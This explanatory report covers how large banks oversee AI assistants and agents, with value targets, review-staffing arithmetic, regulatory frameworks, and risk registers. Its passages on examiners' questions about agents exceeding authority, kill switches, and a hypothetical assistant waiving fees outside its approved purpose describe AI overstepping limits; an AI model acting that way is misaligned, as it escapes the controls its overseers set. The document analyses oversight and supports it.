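# How large banks oversee AI across millions of customer interactions

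## Value targets, volumes and the arithmetic of human review

Large banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers' questions, prompt call-centre staff, screen payments for fraud and score loan applications. Overseeing these systems involves finding out how they treat customers, correcting them when they go wrong, and proving to the board, auditors and regulators that the bank does both. When employees handled every conversation, other employees could check an acceptable share of them. An AI system can hold more conversations in a day than a review team can read in a month, and the gains that banks have promised investors depend on most of those conversations ending without an employee seeing them.

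### What banks count as AI

The term "AI" covers several technologies, which fail in different ways. A scoring model takes facts about a customer or a payment and returns a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Banks have used these models for decades. A scripted assistant recognises what a customer is asking and returns an answer that staff wrote in advance. Generative AI composes its answer using a language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. An agent produces text and also takes actions, such as moving money or changing a customer's record.

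Erica, the virtual assistant that Bank of America launched in 2018, is an example of the older kind of assistant operating at very large scale. Erica draws on a library of more than 700 responses, according to the bank's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025). A compliance officer can read and approve every response, so the main remaining risk is that Erica matches a question to the wrong one. A generative assistant has no such library and may give a customer an answer that nobody at the bank has read, so somebody has to review the answers after customers receive them.

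In Bank of America's call centres, generative AI assists the staff, who still speak to customers themselves. More than 18,000 customer service staff use a tool called EricaAssist, which, according to Bank of America (2026), summarises why a client is calling and recommends next steps in under three seconds. Other banks have brought AI into more direct contact with customers. DBS, the Singaporean bank, launched a chatbot called Joy for its corporate customers in July 2025, and Computer Weekly's *DBS rewires operating models for AI reasoning era* quotes the bank's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, as expecting AI to go from "copilot" to "autopilot". In Germany, Commerzbank plans to have AI agents support entire processes, from switching accounts and checking customers' identities to drafting contracts.

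### What banks have told investors

A value target is the yearly cost savings and extra revenue that a bank tells investors it expects from AI. In the strategic plan it presented in February, the Spanish bank Santander (2026) expects data and AI to produce more than €1 billion a year in combined savings and revenue by 2028. It estimates that this will improve its cost-to-income ratio, the share of income spent on running costs, by about one percentage point.

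Santander is still short of its yearly target. East & Partners' *Santander Targets €1 Billion in Business Value from AI* (2026) reports that the bank gained €35 million of value in the first quarter of 2026 and expects to pass €200 million by the fourth. (It also describes the €1 billion as a total for 2026 to 2028, a much easier target than the yearly figure in the bank's own plan.) If the €200 million is a total for 2026, Santander has to increase it fivefold in two years to reach the yearly target. Computer Weekly's *Santander pins €1bn business value gain on AI*, however, reports that the bank had already saved €200 million with AI in 2024. The two reports probably define AI's contribution differently.

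Commerzbank expects AI to generate around €500 million in value a year from 2030. Computer Weekly's *Commerzbank to cut 3,000 jobs as it ‘leverages AI even more’* reports this target alongside €600 million of investment and the loss of about 8% of the workforce. About 70% of the yearly value would come from lower costs, 20% from revenue and 10% from reduced risk, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. People Matters, a human-resources publication, reported a plan to cut some operating costs by 70%, which is a far larger claim and almost certainly a misreading of the same split.

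Reported figures for Société Générale also differ. PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026) reports that the bank expects AI to deliver up to $669 million of its planned savings by 2029. Inc. Russia puts the potential at €500 million to €600 million, of which the bank has included only about €350 million in its 2029 plan. The €350 million is probably the better figure for investors to hold the bank to.

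Lloyds, in the United Kingdom, started with a narrower count. Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026) reports the bank's announcement that more than 50 generative AI solutions delivered around £50 million of value in 2025, and that it expects over £100 million more in 2026 from generative AI and agents. In July the bank launched a strategy that runs to 2030 and makes AI part of a general effort to reduce costs. White (2026), in *Lloyds reports first-half profit up 23%, outlines AI-driven cost-cutting plans*, describes the chief executive's plan to use technology such as AI for this purpose. In its results announcement, republished by the Swedish news service MFN, the bank promises a cost-to-income ratio below 45% in 2030, compared with below 50% for 2026, but gives no separate figure for AI, so outsiders will find it hard to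 tell how much of the improvement comes from AI.

Bank of America's reported AI figures differed in September, October and November 2026. In September its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told a conference that 130 to 140 AI projects had cost $400 million and produced $800 million in benefits, though Inc. Russia notes that he did not say over what period. In October he told analysts that savings would rise from $300 million in 2026 to $700 million in 2027, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*. In November, Observer's *Bank of America CEO Brian Moynihan Seeks Wealth Clients* (2026) reported that he estimated about $700 million of value from roughly $300 million spent in 2026. The $300 million is a saving in the October account and a cost in the November one. Moynihan may have been talking about two different things, or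 one of the outlets may have confused them.

Revenue is harder to credit to AI than cost savings are. JPMorgan Chase said in 2025 that AI tools had helped it sell more to wealthy clients, according to Newsmax's *BofA* (2025), a Reuters story, but some of those clients would have bought anyway. DBS addresses this problem by comparing customers who were offered an AI-driven service with a control group who were not, and counting only the difference, as The Business Times' *DBS unlocks S$1 billion in AI value in 2025* explains. If customers who receive an AI-generated savings suggestion deposit an average of S$50 more than similar customers who receive none, the bank can credit the suggestion with S$50 of extra deposits per recipient.

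On that basis, DBS arrived at S$1 billion for 2025, up from S$750 million in 2024. Forrester's *DBS Bank’s Billion-Dollar AI Dream — Realized* puts 2023 at S$370 million and says that in 2022 the bank hoped to reach S$1 billion within five years. The total covers far more than chatbots. DBS's *CIO statement* attributes it to data analytics and machine learning as well as AI, and counts over 2,000 models across more than 430 AI uses. An AI use is one system put to one purpose, such as answering questions about card fees. The average is about S$2.3 million per use. Some uses must earn much more than that and many much less, but the bank has hundreds of them to oversee.

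A control group is better evidence than a chief executive's estimate, but it still measures benefit to the bank. Investors cannot learn from any of these value figures how often the AI was wrong. A customer who follows bad advice, loses money and never complains would not lower the figure, and might raise it if the advice was to buy one of the bank's products. Inc. Russia also points out that no one outside the banks has confirmed the sums that Bank of America, Société Générale and Commerzbank have named.

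### How many interactions there are

Banks save money on customer service when AI handles a conversation without an employee. People Matters reports that Commerzbank's assistant for retail customers, Ava, handles around 30,000 enquiries a month and settles more than 70% of them without staff. In the Reuters story, Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's chief technology and information officer, said Erica has done work that would otherwise have required 11,000 employees.

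Erica also has the most extensive published record of any assistant, though its figures need careful reading. Clients now interact with it nearly 200 million times a quarter, according to a fact sheet that Bank of America (2026) updated in October. That is about 66 million times a month, and the total since 2018 is 3.8 billion. Observer reports that the bank plans a new generation of Erica and hopes to reach another 10 million customers with it.

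An "interaction", however, need not be a conversation. Fortune (2025) describes a monthly count that includes both chatbot exchanges and alerts that Erica sends unprompted, such as a warning that a merchant may have charged a client twice. When total interactions reached 3 billion in August 2025, Bank of America's announcement mentioned 1.7 billion "proactive, personalized insights". If the 3 billion includes these, as the announcement implies, clients started only about 1.3 billion interactions themselves. According to the same announcement, clients had spent 18.7 million hours conversing with Erica. That averages about 52 seconds for each of the 1.3 billion interactions.

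Bank of America's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports 16.6 billion logins and 13.3 billion alerts in 2025, most of which did not involve an AI conversation. Erica accounted for nearly 700 million interactions that year. DBS reports that over 20,000 corporate customers have used Joy, but this gives little indication of how many conversations they had. Anyone planning oversight needs a count of the exchanges in which a system told a customer something that could be wrong, or did something it should not have done. Alerts can also be wrong, but a reviewer can check the rule that produces them once, whereas free conversation has to be read case by case.

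### How banks checked people and models before

Banks recorded human employees' calls and had supervisors listen to a small share of them. The supervisors used a scorecard to record whether the employee had confirmed the caller's identity, quoted the right fee, read out any legally required wording, and noticed if the caller was in distress. If an employee takes 30 calls a day, or about 600 a month, a supervisor who listens to six a month hears 1% of them.

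Six calls were more or less enough because the supervisor was judging the employee. They gave some impression of the person's habits, and a careless employee could mislead only the few hundred customers they spoke to. A single AI system may answer every customer, so if it misstates a fee, it may mislead everyone who asks until someone corrects it. One correction can then fix every later answer.

Models had their own regime, model risk management, which covers testing, approving, monitoring and independently challenging them. For a credit-scoring model, the team that builds it typically documents the data it uses and the assumptions it makes. A validator who had no part in building it runs it on past loans and compares predicted defaults with actual ones. A committee then approves it for a stated purpose, and staff repeat the comparison as new loans age. This works because borrowers eventually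 repay or default, so the bank finds out which predictions were wrong. A conversation about a card fee has no comparable outcome to check. The customer may never discover a mistake in it, and unless someone complains, the bank learns of the mistake only by examining the conversation.

Banks divide responsibility for such checks among three lines of defence: the business that runs the system, the risk and compliance staff who challenge that business, and the internal auditors who check both. For an assistant that answers questions about card fees, the card department would review conversations, compliance staff would question how the department chose them and what it counted as an error, and auditors would test whether both groups had done what they claimed.

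With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. EricaAssist fits this description because the employee decides what to pass on to the caller. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. When Ava settles an enquiry without staff, it has a human on the loop at best, and that term overstates the oversight of any system with too many conversations for a person to watch more than a few.

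The other distinction is between a control and assurance. A control is something that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that stops an agent from sending a large payment until an employee approves it. Assurance is evidence that the control works, such as a log in which an auditor can confirm that the system held back every payment above the limit, and a test in which someone tried to get one through. In its announcement about EricaAssist, Bank of America says that the tool operates with "strong governance, transparency, and accountability". This claims that controls exist but gives no evidence that they work, which is acceptable in a press release but would not satisfy a bank supervisor.

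Weak controls can cost a bank more than AI brings in. International Business Times reported that on the day in October when Moynihan described AI savings to analysts, the bank published third-quarter results that included a $1.2 billion penalty for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. The publication did not blame AI for the failures, but the penalty was larger than any of the yearly AI benefits Moynihan had named.

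### The example bank

The calculations below use a hypothetical bank, called the example bank. All its figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Its AI handles 10 million conversations a month. One in 10,000, or 1,000 a month, contains a serious error, meaning one that could cost a customer money, breach a legal duty or harm a vulnerable person. Reviewing a conversation takes six minutes, because the reviewer has to read it, look up the account and the terms that applied, and record a judgement. Each reviewer spends 120 hours a month on reviews, enough for 1,200 conversations, and costs £50,000 a year. The bank has told investors to expect £300 million a year from AI, a sum between those that Lloyds and Commerzbank have announced.

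If the bank wanted a person to review every conversation, the sum would be:

10,000,000 conversations × 6 minutes = 60,000,000 minutes, or 1,000,000 hours a month

10,000,000 conversations ÷ 1,200 reviews per reviewer = about 8,333 reviewers

Those reviewers would cost more than the whole value target. Reviewing 1% of conversations would take about 83 people.

The same assumptions about reviewers, applied to the real assistants, give very different answers.

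| System | Volume a month | Reviewers to read everything | Reviewers to read 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example bank | 10 million | 8,333 | 83 |
| Erica, all interactions | about 66 million | about 55,000 | about 550 |
| Erica, without unprompted insights | about 29 million | about 24,000 | about 240 |
| Ava | 30,000 | 25 | fewer than 1 |

The third row excludes unprompted insights, assuming they still make up the same share of Erica's interactions as they did in the total to August 2025. At six minutes each, reviewing the remaining interactions would take more than twice as many people as the 11,000 employees whose work Erica is supposed to do. Six minutes is generous for an exchange that lasts 52 seconds. At one minute each, about 4,000 reviewers would be enough, but they would still use up more than a third of the labour saved and would have little time to look anything up.

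By contrast, 25 people could read everything Ava writes, so a bank with a small or new assistant can review all of its output until volumes grow. The example bank passed that point long ago. It can easily staff a team of 83, but that team would read only 100,000 of its 10 million monthly conversations.

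## What bank supervisors ask to see

Supervisors generally want a bank to show that it knows where it uses AI, that a named person is responsible for each system, that its controls work and that it can correct mistakes. The consequences for a bank that cannot show this depend on whether the request is based on a law, guidance or an examiner's aid. No supervisor in the main banking centres has said whether reading 100,000 of 10 million conversations a month is enough.

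A bank that breaks a law or a binding rule can face penalties and claims from customers. Guidance describes practices that a supervisor considers sensible, and a bank can usually depart from it for a good reason. An examiner's aid lists what a supervisor's own staff might look at during an inspection. For generative AI, the United States relies on guidance and examiners' aids in addition to ordinary consumer law. The United Kingdom and the European Union have more binding rules that affect how a bank oversees its systems, although few mention chatbots.

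### The American guidance of April 2026

For 15 years American banks managed model risk under guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Reserve; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

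The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A system that estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting meets this definition, but a sum in a spreadsheet does not, nor does software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". At the example bank, the guidance would cover the model that sets a customer's overdraft limit, but not the assistant that explains the limit.

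The guidance is mild even for the overdraft model. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In its news release, the OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and examine banks according to their risks. Supervisors can still act against a bank that neglects its models, but only for breaking a law or operating unsafely.

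The agencies also promised to issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", covering generative and agentic systems. Such a request collects opinions before the agencies decide whether to act, and creates no rules. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story, still described it as a plan, and the agencies appear not to have issued it since. The FDIC has published a separate request, but according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it is about how the agency should examine banks' IT, with agentic AI as one of several threats.

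### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, partly filled the gap that the April guidance had left. It introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in everyday business. The US government adopted that phrase as its term for AI in an executive order that autumn, so the framework applies even to an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic systems and leaves other models to the April guidance.

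The OCC's framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence" is an aid for examiners. The OCC says that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its wording is therefore loose. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

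Law firms have nonetheless told banks to read the framework closely. Those firms earn fees from such advice, but it is probably right. An examiner using the framework will tend to ask the questions in it, and a bank that has never considered them will struggle to answer.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, and that the technology's sophistication matters less. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The OCC sketches four risk tiers on this basis and divides the examiner's work into sixteen components under six pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars.

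| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorised actions | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting |
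| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Whether the controls continue to work | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a bank write down a system's purpose in terms that can be tested. "Answers questions about cards" is too vague, but a bank could write "Quotes fees only from the current fee schedule, never waives a fee and passes every dispute to an employee", which a tester can check by, for example, asking for a waiver. Examiners may treat anything the system does outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable, such as an unauthorized fee waiver for a deserving customer.

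**Human oversight.** Like banks, the OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, and either arrangement has to work in practice. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or halt what the system does, and that having many actions to approve may weaken their review.

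The example bank could be tempted into this weakness. It needs about 8,333 people to approve every conversation at six minutes each. If each person approved ten times as many, it would need only 833, at a cost of about £42 million a year, which its value target would easily cover. But each reviewer would then have 36 seconds to read a conversation, look up the account and decide. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) quotes the OCC's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click".

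A human on the loop faces a similar difficulty. Someone watching a dashboard can suspend a system that has been misquoting a fee all morning, but can do little about a single conversation that ends within a minute.

**Monitoring.** The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. At the example bank, 99.99% of conversations are free of serious error, which would look excellent in a report to the board, but the other 0.01% amounts to 1,000 customers a month.

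**Testing.** A bank can validate a conventional credit model at one point in time and expect the same inputs to give the same score the next day. A generative system may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may change it in the meantime. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) therefore highlights the OCC's view that a single validation may not be enough. The testing methods the OCC lists include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and using one language model to judge another's answers. The OCC lets each bank decide which mix of methods to use and how many tests to run.

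**Records and audit.** Banks should consider keeping enough information to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Suppose a customer complains in March that an AI assistant told her in January that her card had no foreign transaction fee. A transcript would confirm the error, but to explain it the bank would also need to know which fee document the system consulted, which model version was running and what had changed since. The OCC adds that internal auditors may need to examine consequential, highly autonomous or fast-changing systems more often or more deeply.

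Many banks buy their AI from suppliers who build on another company's language model. A bank may have no contract with that company and may not even know that it depends on it, but the bank is still accountable. Another National Law Review article says the OCC suggests that banks consider whether their suppliers must warn them of material changes and whether the banks have the right to test, restrict or switch off the product. Without such terms, a supplier might change an assistant after the example bank has approved it, without telling the bank.

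**Harm to customers.** The OCC specifically mentions hallucinations (plausible but false statements from a language model) about fees, rates, account status and policies. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that if a system misleads customers, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's loss and have someone independent verify that the repair is complete. A bank that keeps only a 1% sample of its conversations could not identify everyone affected, so it has to store all of them, even if nobody reads most of them.

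### What happens to a bank that falls short

Departing from the OCC's framework is not, by itself, grounds for formal criticism. But the bank must still follow existing law, and a false statement about a fee can violate the US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices whether an employee or an AI system made it.

The main formal criticism that an examiner can make is a "matter requiring attention", which the bank then has to put right. Crowell & Moring explain that the OCC and FDIC raised the bar for these on 2 November 2026, two days before the framework appeared. Examiners now need either an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. The possibility of a future violation is not enough. (The Federal Reserve has dealt with the question separately.)

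Suppose an examiner finds that the example bank does not know how often its assistant gives dangerous answers. Under the new standard, that might not justify a matter requiring attention unless it also created enough financial risk. If the bank had measured its errors carefully and found 1,000 a month, some of them would probably be actual violations. The standard could therefore give a bank a reason not to measure its errors carefully. The reason is weak, since customers can still complain or sue, but supervision ought to encourage careful measurement.

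Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the agencies to scrap the policies that tightened limits on bank examiners. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, she is concerned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-related risks. State regulators have their own AI framework, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released in September 2026 for examining state-chartered institutions.

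### The questions regulators put to banks in October

Examiners have been asking about AI before a framework is in place. One of CNA's sources said that by June, AI came up in every bank examination. Examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and asked whether they had "kill switches" to turn systems off. They also asked whether a system could access or infer customer data without permission.

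By October the questions had become more specific about agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), also a Reuters story, reports that the OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve were asking:

- what limits banks place on AI systems, and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority;
- how banks monitor and approve what agents do;
- whether banks can track and audit an agent's decisions;
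- whether people remain involved in key decisions;
- how a bank would shut an autonomous system down;
- whether banks use Chinese-developed models, or agents in their cyber defences.

The reports rely on anonymous sources, and the agencies declined to comment in October. The sources said regulators were gathering information and had not begun to tell banks what to do. Still, the list resembles the framework the OCC published three weeks later, which makes it more credible.

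None of the reported questions is about how often a customer-service system gives a wrong answer. Regulators seem more worried about an agent that moves money or lets in a hacker than about a chatbot that misquotes a fee, which is understandable because such an agent could do more damage in an hour. But a bank could answer all of these questions well and still know very little about its 10 million conversations.

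### The United Kingdom

British supervisors have fewer documents about AI but more binding duties that apply to it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its expectations for models in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks, including the largest, that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

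The PRA's definition of a model in SS1/23 includes systems with qualitative outputs, whereas the definition in the American guidance requires quantitative estimates. The PRA's definition can therefore cover a language model that answers customers in words. A bank should be able to show the PRA an inventory that includes the model, a tier that reflects its importance, a validation by people independent of its developers, and the name of the senior manager responsible for the whole framework. These are expectations rather than law, but a supervisor would probably follow up with a large bank that ignored them.

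The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, introduced the binding Consumer Duty in July 2023. Banks must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. They must also monitor the outcomes customers get, including whether some groups fare worse than others, and the board must review an assessment of the results at least once a year.

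The Duty has no special rules for AI, which arguably makes it more demanding. Passing tests doesn't prove that customers understood a model's answers or got the help they needed. If the example bank's assistant gives clear answers to most people but confuses recently bereaved customers, the bank must be able to notice, and an average satisfaction score would probably hide the problem.

The third British element is the senior managers regime, which makes individual managers accountable. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, regulators can take action against that manager for failing to take steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken. The executive in charge of customer service therefore needs their own record of which reports on the assistant they asked for, what they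 learned about errors, and what they did next. Assurances from the technology team would be a poor defence if nobody had asked the team for evidence.

The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan to introduce rules specifically for AI and preferred to rely on duties such as these. The Bank of England has recently been concerned with resilience. Khaleej Times reports that British supervisors have encouraged the largest banks to examine recovery systems entirely separate from their main technology, and to use advanced AI to find weaknesses in their own software. UK authorities intend to work with the industry on this rather than impose new requirements, according to the same report.

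### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject, but most of its requirements apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Detecting financial fraud is expressly exempt, and answering customers' questions is not on the high-risk list. For an ordinary chatbot, a bank's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. Most of the example bank's 10 million conversations would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but all of those rules would apply to a model that helped decide on loans.

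For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to trust it too much, overriding its output and stopping it. Under Article 26, a bank that deploys a credit-scoring system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A bank that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties.

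These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. The delay gives banks 16 more months to comply, during which supervisors could have been learning what good compliance looks like.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a machine if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan is the standard example. A bank may still automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the customer's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer explain their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

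A bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee issue the refusal if the employee simply follows the score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Under this ruling, as in the OCC's warning about nominal clicks, the employee's actual influence matters more than their presence. A bank could provide some evidence of that influence by recording how often employees depart from the score and why.

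The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro zone's largest banks, has concentrated on cyber threats. In July it gave banks until the end of October to produce plans for countering attacks that use AI. A source cited by Khaleej Times also says euro zone banks must map where they and their suppliers use AI, and be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some firms.

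### Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has had voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI since 2018. In November 2025 it proposed fuller guidelines on AI risk management, which cover generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI, assess how much each use matters based on its impact, complexity and the bank's reliance on it, and apply proportionate controls throughout the system's life. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk.

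In an August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumer protection, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of deploying generative AI that deals with customers. Banks should also tell customers that the service uses generative AI and, as far as practicable, let them opt out or ask for a person to intervene.

Having a person approve every answer is sensible for a new assistant with a few thousand conversations, but a bank the size of the example bank would need 8,333 reviewers to keep doing it. The circular does not define when the "early stage" ends. A bank that wants to end human approval should probably decide in advance what evidence would justify it, such as a low error rate over several months of full review, because a date in a project plan would not persuade a sceptical supervisor.

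The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has applied CPS 230, a binding standard on operational risk, since July 2025. The standard is not specific to AI. It requires banks to test regularly whether their controls are well designed and work in practice, with more frequent tests for more important risks, and to fix the weaknesses they find. Banks must treat handling customer enquiries as a critical operation unless they can justify not doing so. They must decide how much disruption they can tolerate for each critical operation, so an AI assistant that answers most customers needs a fallback that the bank has tested.

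### Vague rules and prescriptive ones

None of these texts sets a sample size or review rate for AI conversations. Hong Kong comes closest by calling for a human in the loop, which amounts to reviewing every conversation, but only for an early period of unspecified length. Elsewhere, a bank has to choose a rate and defend it.

Some critics think regulators have left too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article about the April guidance, accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but argues that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it, although examiners would still ask banks how they tested and challenged their AI. On this view, a bank was free to choose its answer but could not know whether it was good enough. The OCC's framework has since given banks a much better idea of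 the questions, but it still does not specify what counts as a satisfactory answer.

State attorneys general have taken the complaint to Congress. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), they want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

The usual argument for leaving rules open is that AI changes too quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical for this reason, but insists that banks must still address the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

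Banks also appear to misuse detailed guidance. The agencies published guidance on managing suppliers in 2023 and now propose to replace it. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies found some banks had read the suggestions as requirements and applied heightened oversight to every supplier, whatever the risk. The same could easily happen with AI. If a regulator suggested reviewing 1% of conversations, many banks would review exactly 1% of every kind of conversation. Commerzbank's Ava would get 300 reviews a month, too few to find rare errors, and the example bank would need 83 reviewers, who would spend part of their time on conversations about branch opening hours.

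A universal review rate would therefore be a mistake. But the critics are right that "proportionate to risk" is too easy to satisfy. One bank could review 1% of its conversations and another 0.01%, and both could call this proportionate without knowing how many serious errors they were missing. Regulators could avoid both problems by asking each bank to state the rate of serious errors it will accept in each AI use and to provide evidence that the true rate is lower. The bank could still choose its method, and examiners would have a specific claim to check.

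For now, a bank that operates in several countries has to assemble its evidence from texts of very different force:

| Place | Text | Status | Evidence to have ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Model guidance of April 2026 (SR 26-2) | Guidance; excludes generative and agentic AI | Validation, monitoring and governance of scoring models |
| US | OCC framework of November 2026 | Examiner's aid | Testable purpose, real human oversight, test results, logs, audits, repairs to customers |
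| US | Consumer protection law | Law | Accurate statements to customers; correction of false ones |
| UK | PRA statement SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | Model inventory, tiers, independent validation, responsible senior manager |
| UK | Consumer Duty | Binding rules | Outcomes for customers, including differences between groups; yearly board assessment |
| UK | Senior managers regime | Law and binding rules | Statement of responsibilities; record of the reasonable steps each manager took |
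| EU | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 | For credit scoring: competent overseers, monitoring, logs for at least six months |
| EU | GDPR, Article 22 | Law | Legal basis for automated decisions; human intervention when a customer asks |
| Singapore | MAS proposal of November 2025 | Proposed guidelines | AI inventory, assessment of each use, controls throughout its life |
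| Hong Kong | HKMA circular of August 2024 | Guidance | Human in the loop at first, disclosure to customers, a route to a person |
| Australia | APRA standard CPS 230 | Binding standard | Regular tests of controls, corrected weaknesses, a working fallback |

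## Listing AI uses, ranking them by risk and testing them before launch

A bank needs a register of its AI uses because it cannot prove that it controls a system it does not know it has. It also needs a risk tier for each use and tests that the use must pass before customers depend on it. The tier determines how much testing, oversight and monitoring a use gets, so a ranking mistake affects all three.

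### What goes into the register

Banks have to decide what counts as one entry in the list. If the example bank listed only its models, a single entry might cover a language model that both tells customers when branches open and moves their money. Listing uses gives each task its own entry. Each entry should still name the model so that the bank can find every affected use when a supplier changes it. An agent's entry should also list each action it is allowed to take, since an agent that can only read balances becomes far more dangerous once it can make payments.

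According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests linking each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements (what takes over if the system stops). The firm's own advice is to treat each agent that a supplier runs for the bank as a separate use. The example bank's entry for its card-fee assistant could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Answering customers' questions about card fees |
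| Owner | Head of card services |
| Model and supplier | Name and version of the language model; company that hosts it |
| Data it may read | Current fee schedule; the customer's card type |
| Permitted actions | Quote a fee; pass the customer to an employee |
| Forbidden actions | Waive or refund a fee; change an account |
| Tier and oversight | Tier 3; human on the loop |
| Status | Live; date of last test |
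| Monitoring | Monthly error rate and complaints |
| Fallback | Call centre and published fee list |

The owner should be one named person in the business unit that uses the system, with the authority to switch it off. The engineer who built the assistant may understand it better, but cannot decide whether the card department should go without it for a day. Because owners change jobs, the register should use staff records to flag any entry whose owner has left.

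Banks know least about AI added to software they already use. DataIQ's *AI governance in banking* describes a private discussion among senior data and AI leaders at banks, who had reasonable oversight of models built in-house but much less confidence about suppliers' features. One said that Microsoft had enabled Claude, Anthropic's language model, in its Copilot assistant without enterprise protection terms. Another said Microsoft "accidentally gave everybody access to build their own agents". These are anecdotes from unnamed speakers, but they are plausible because banks usually discover new systems through purchase requests, and a feature that comes with an update doesn't require one.

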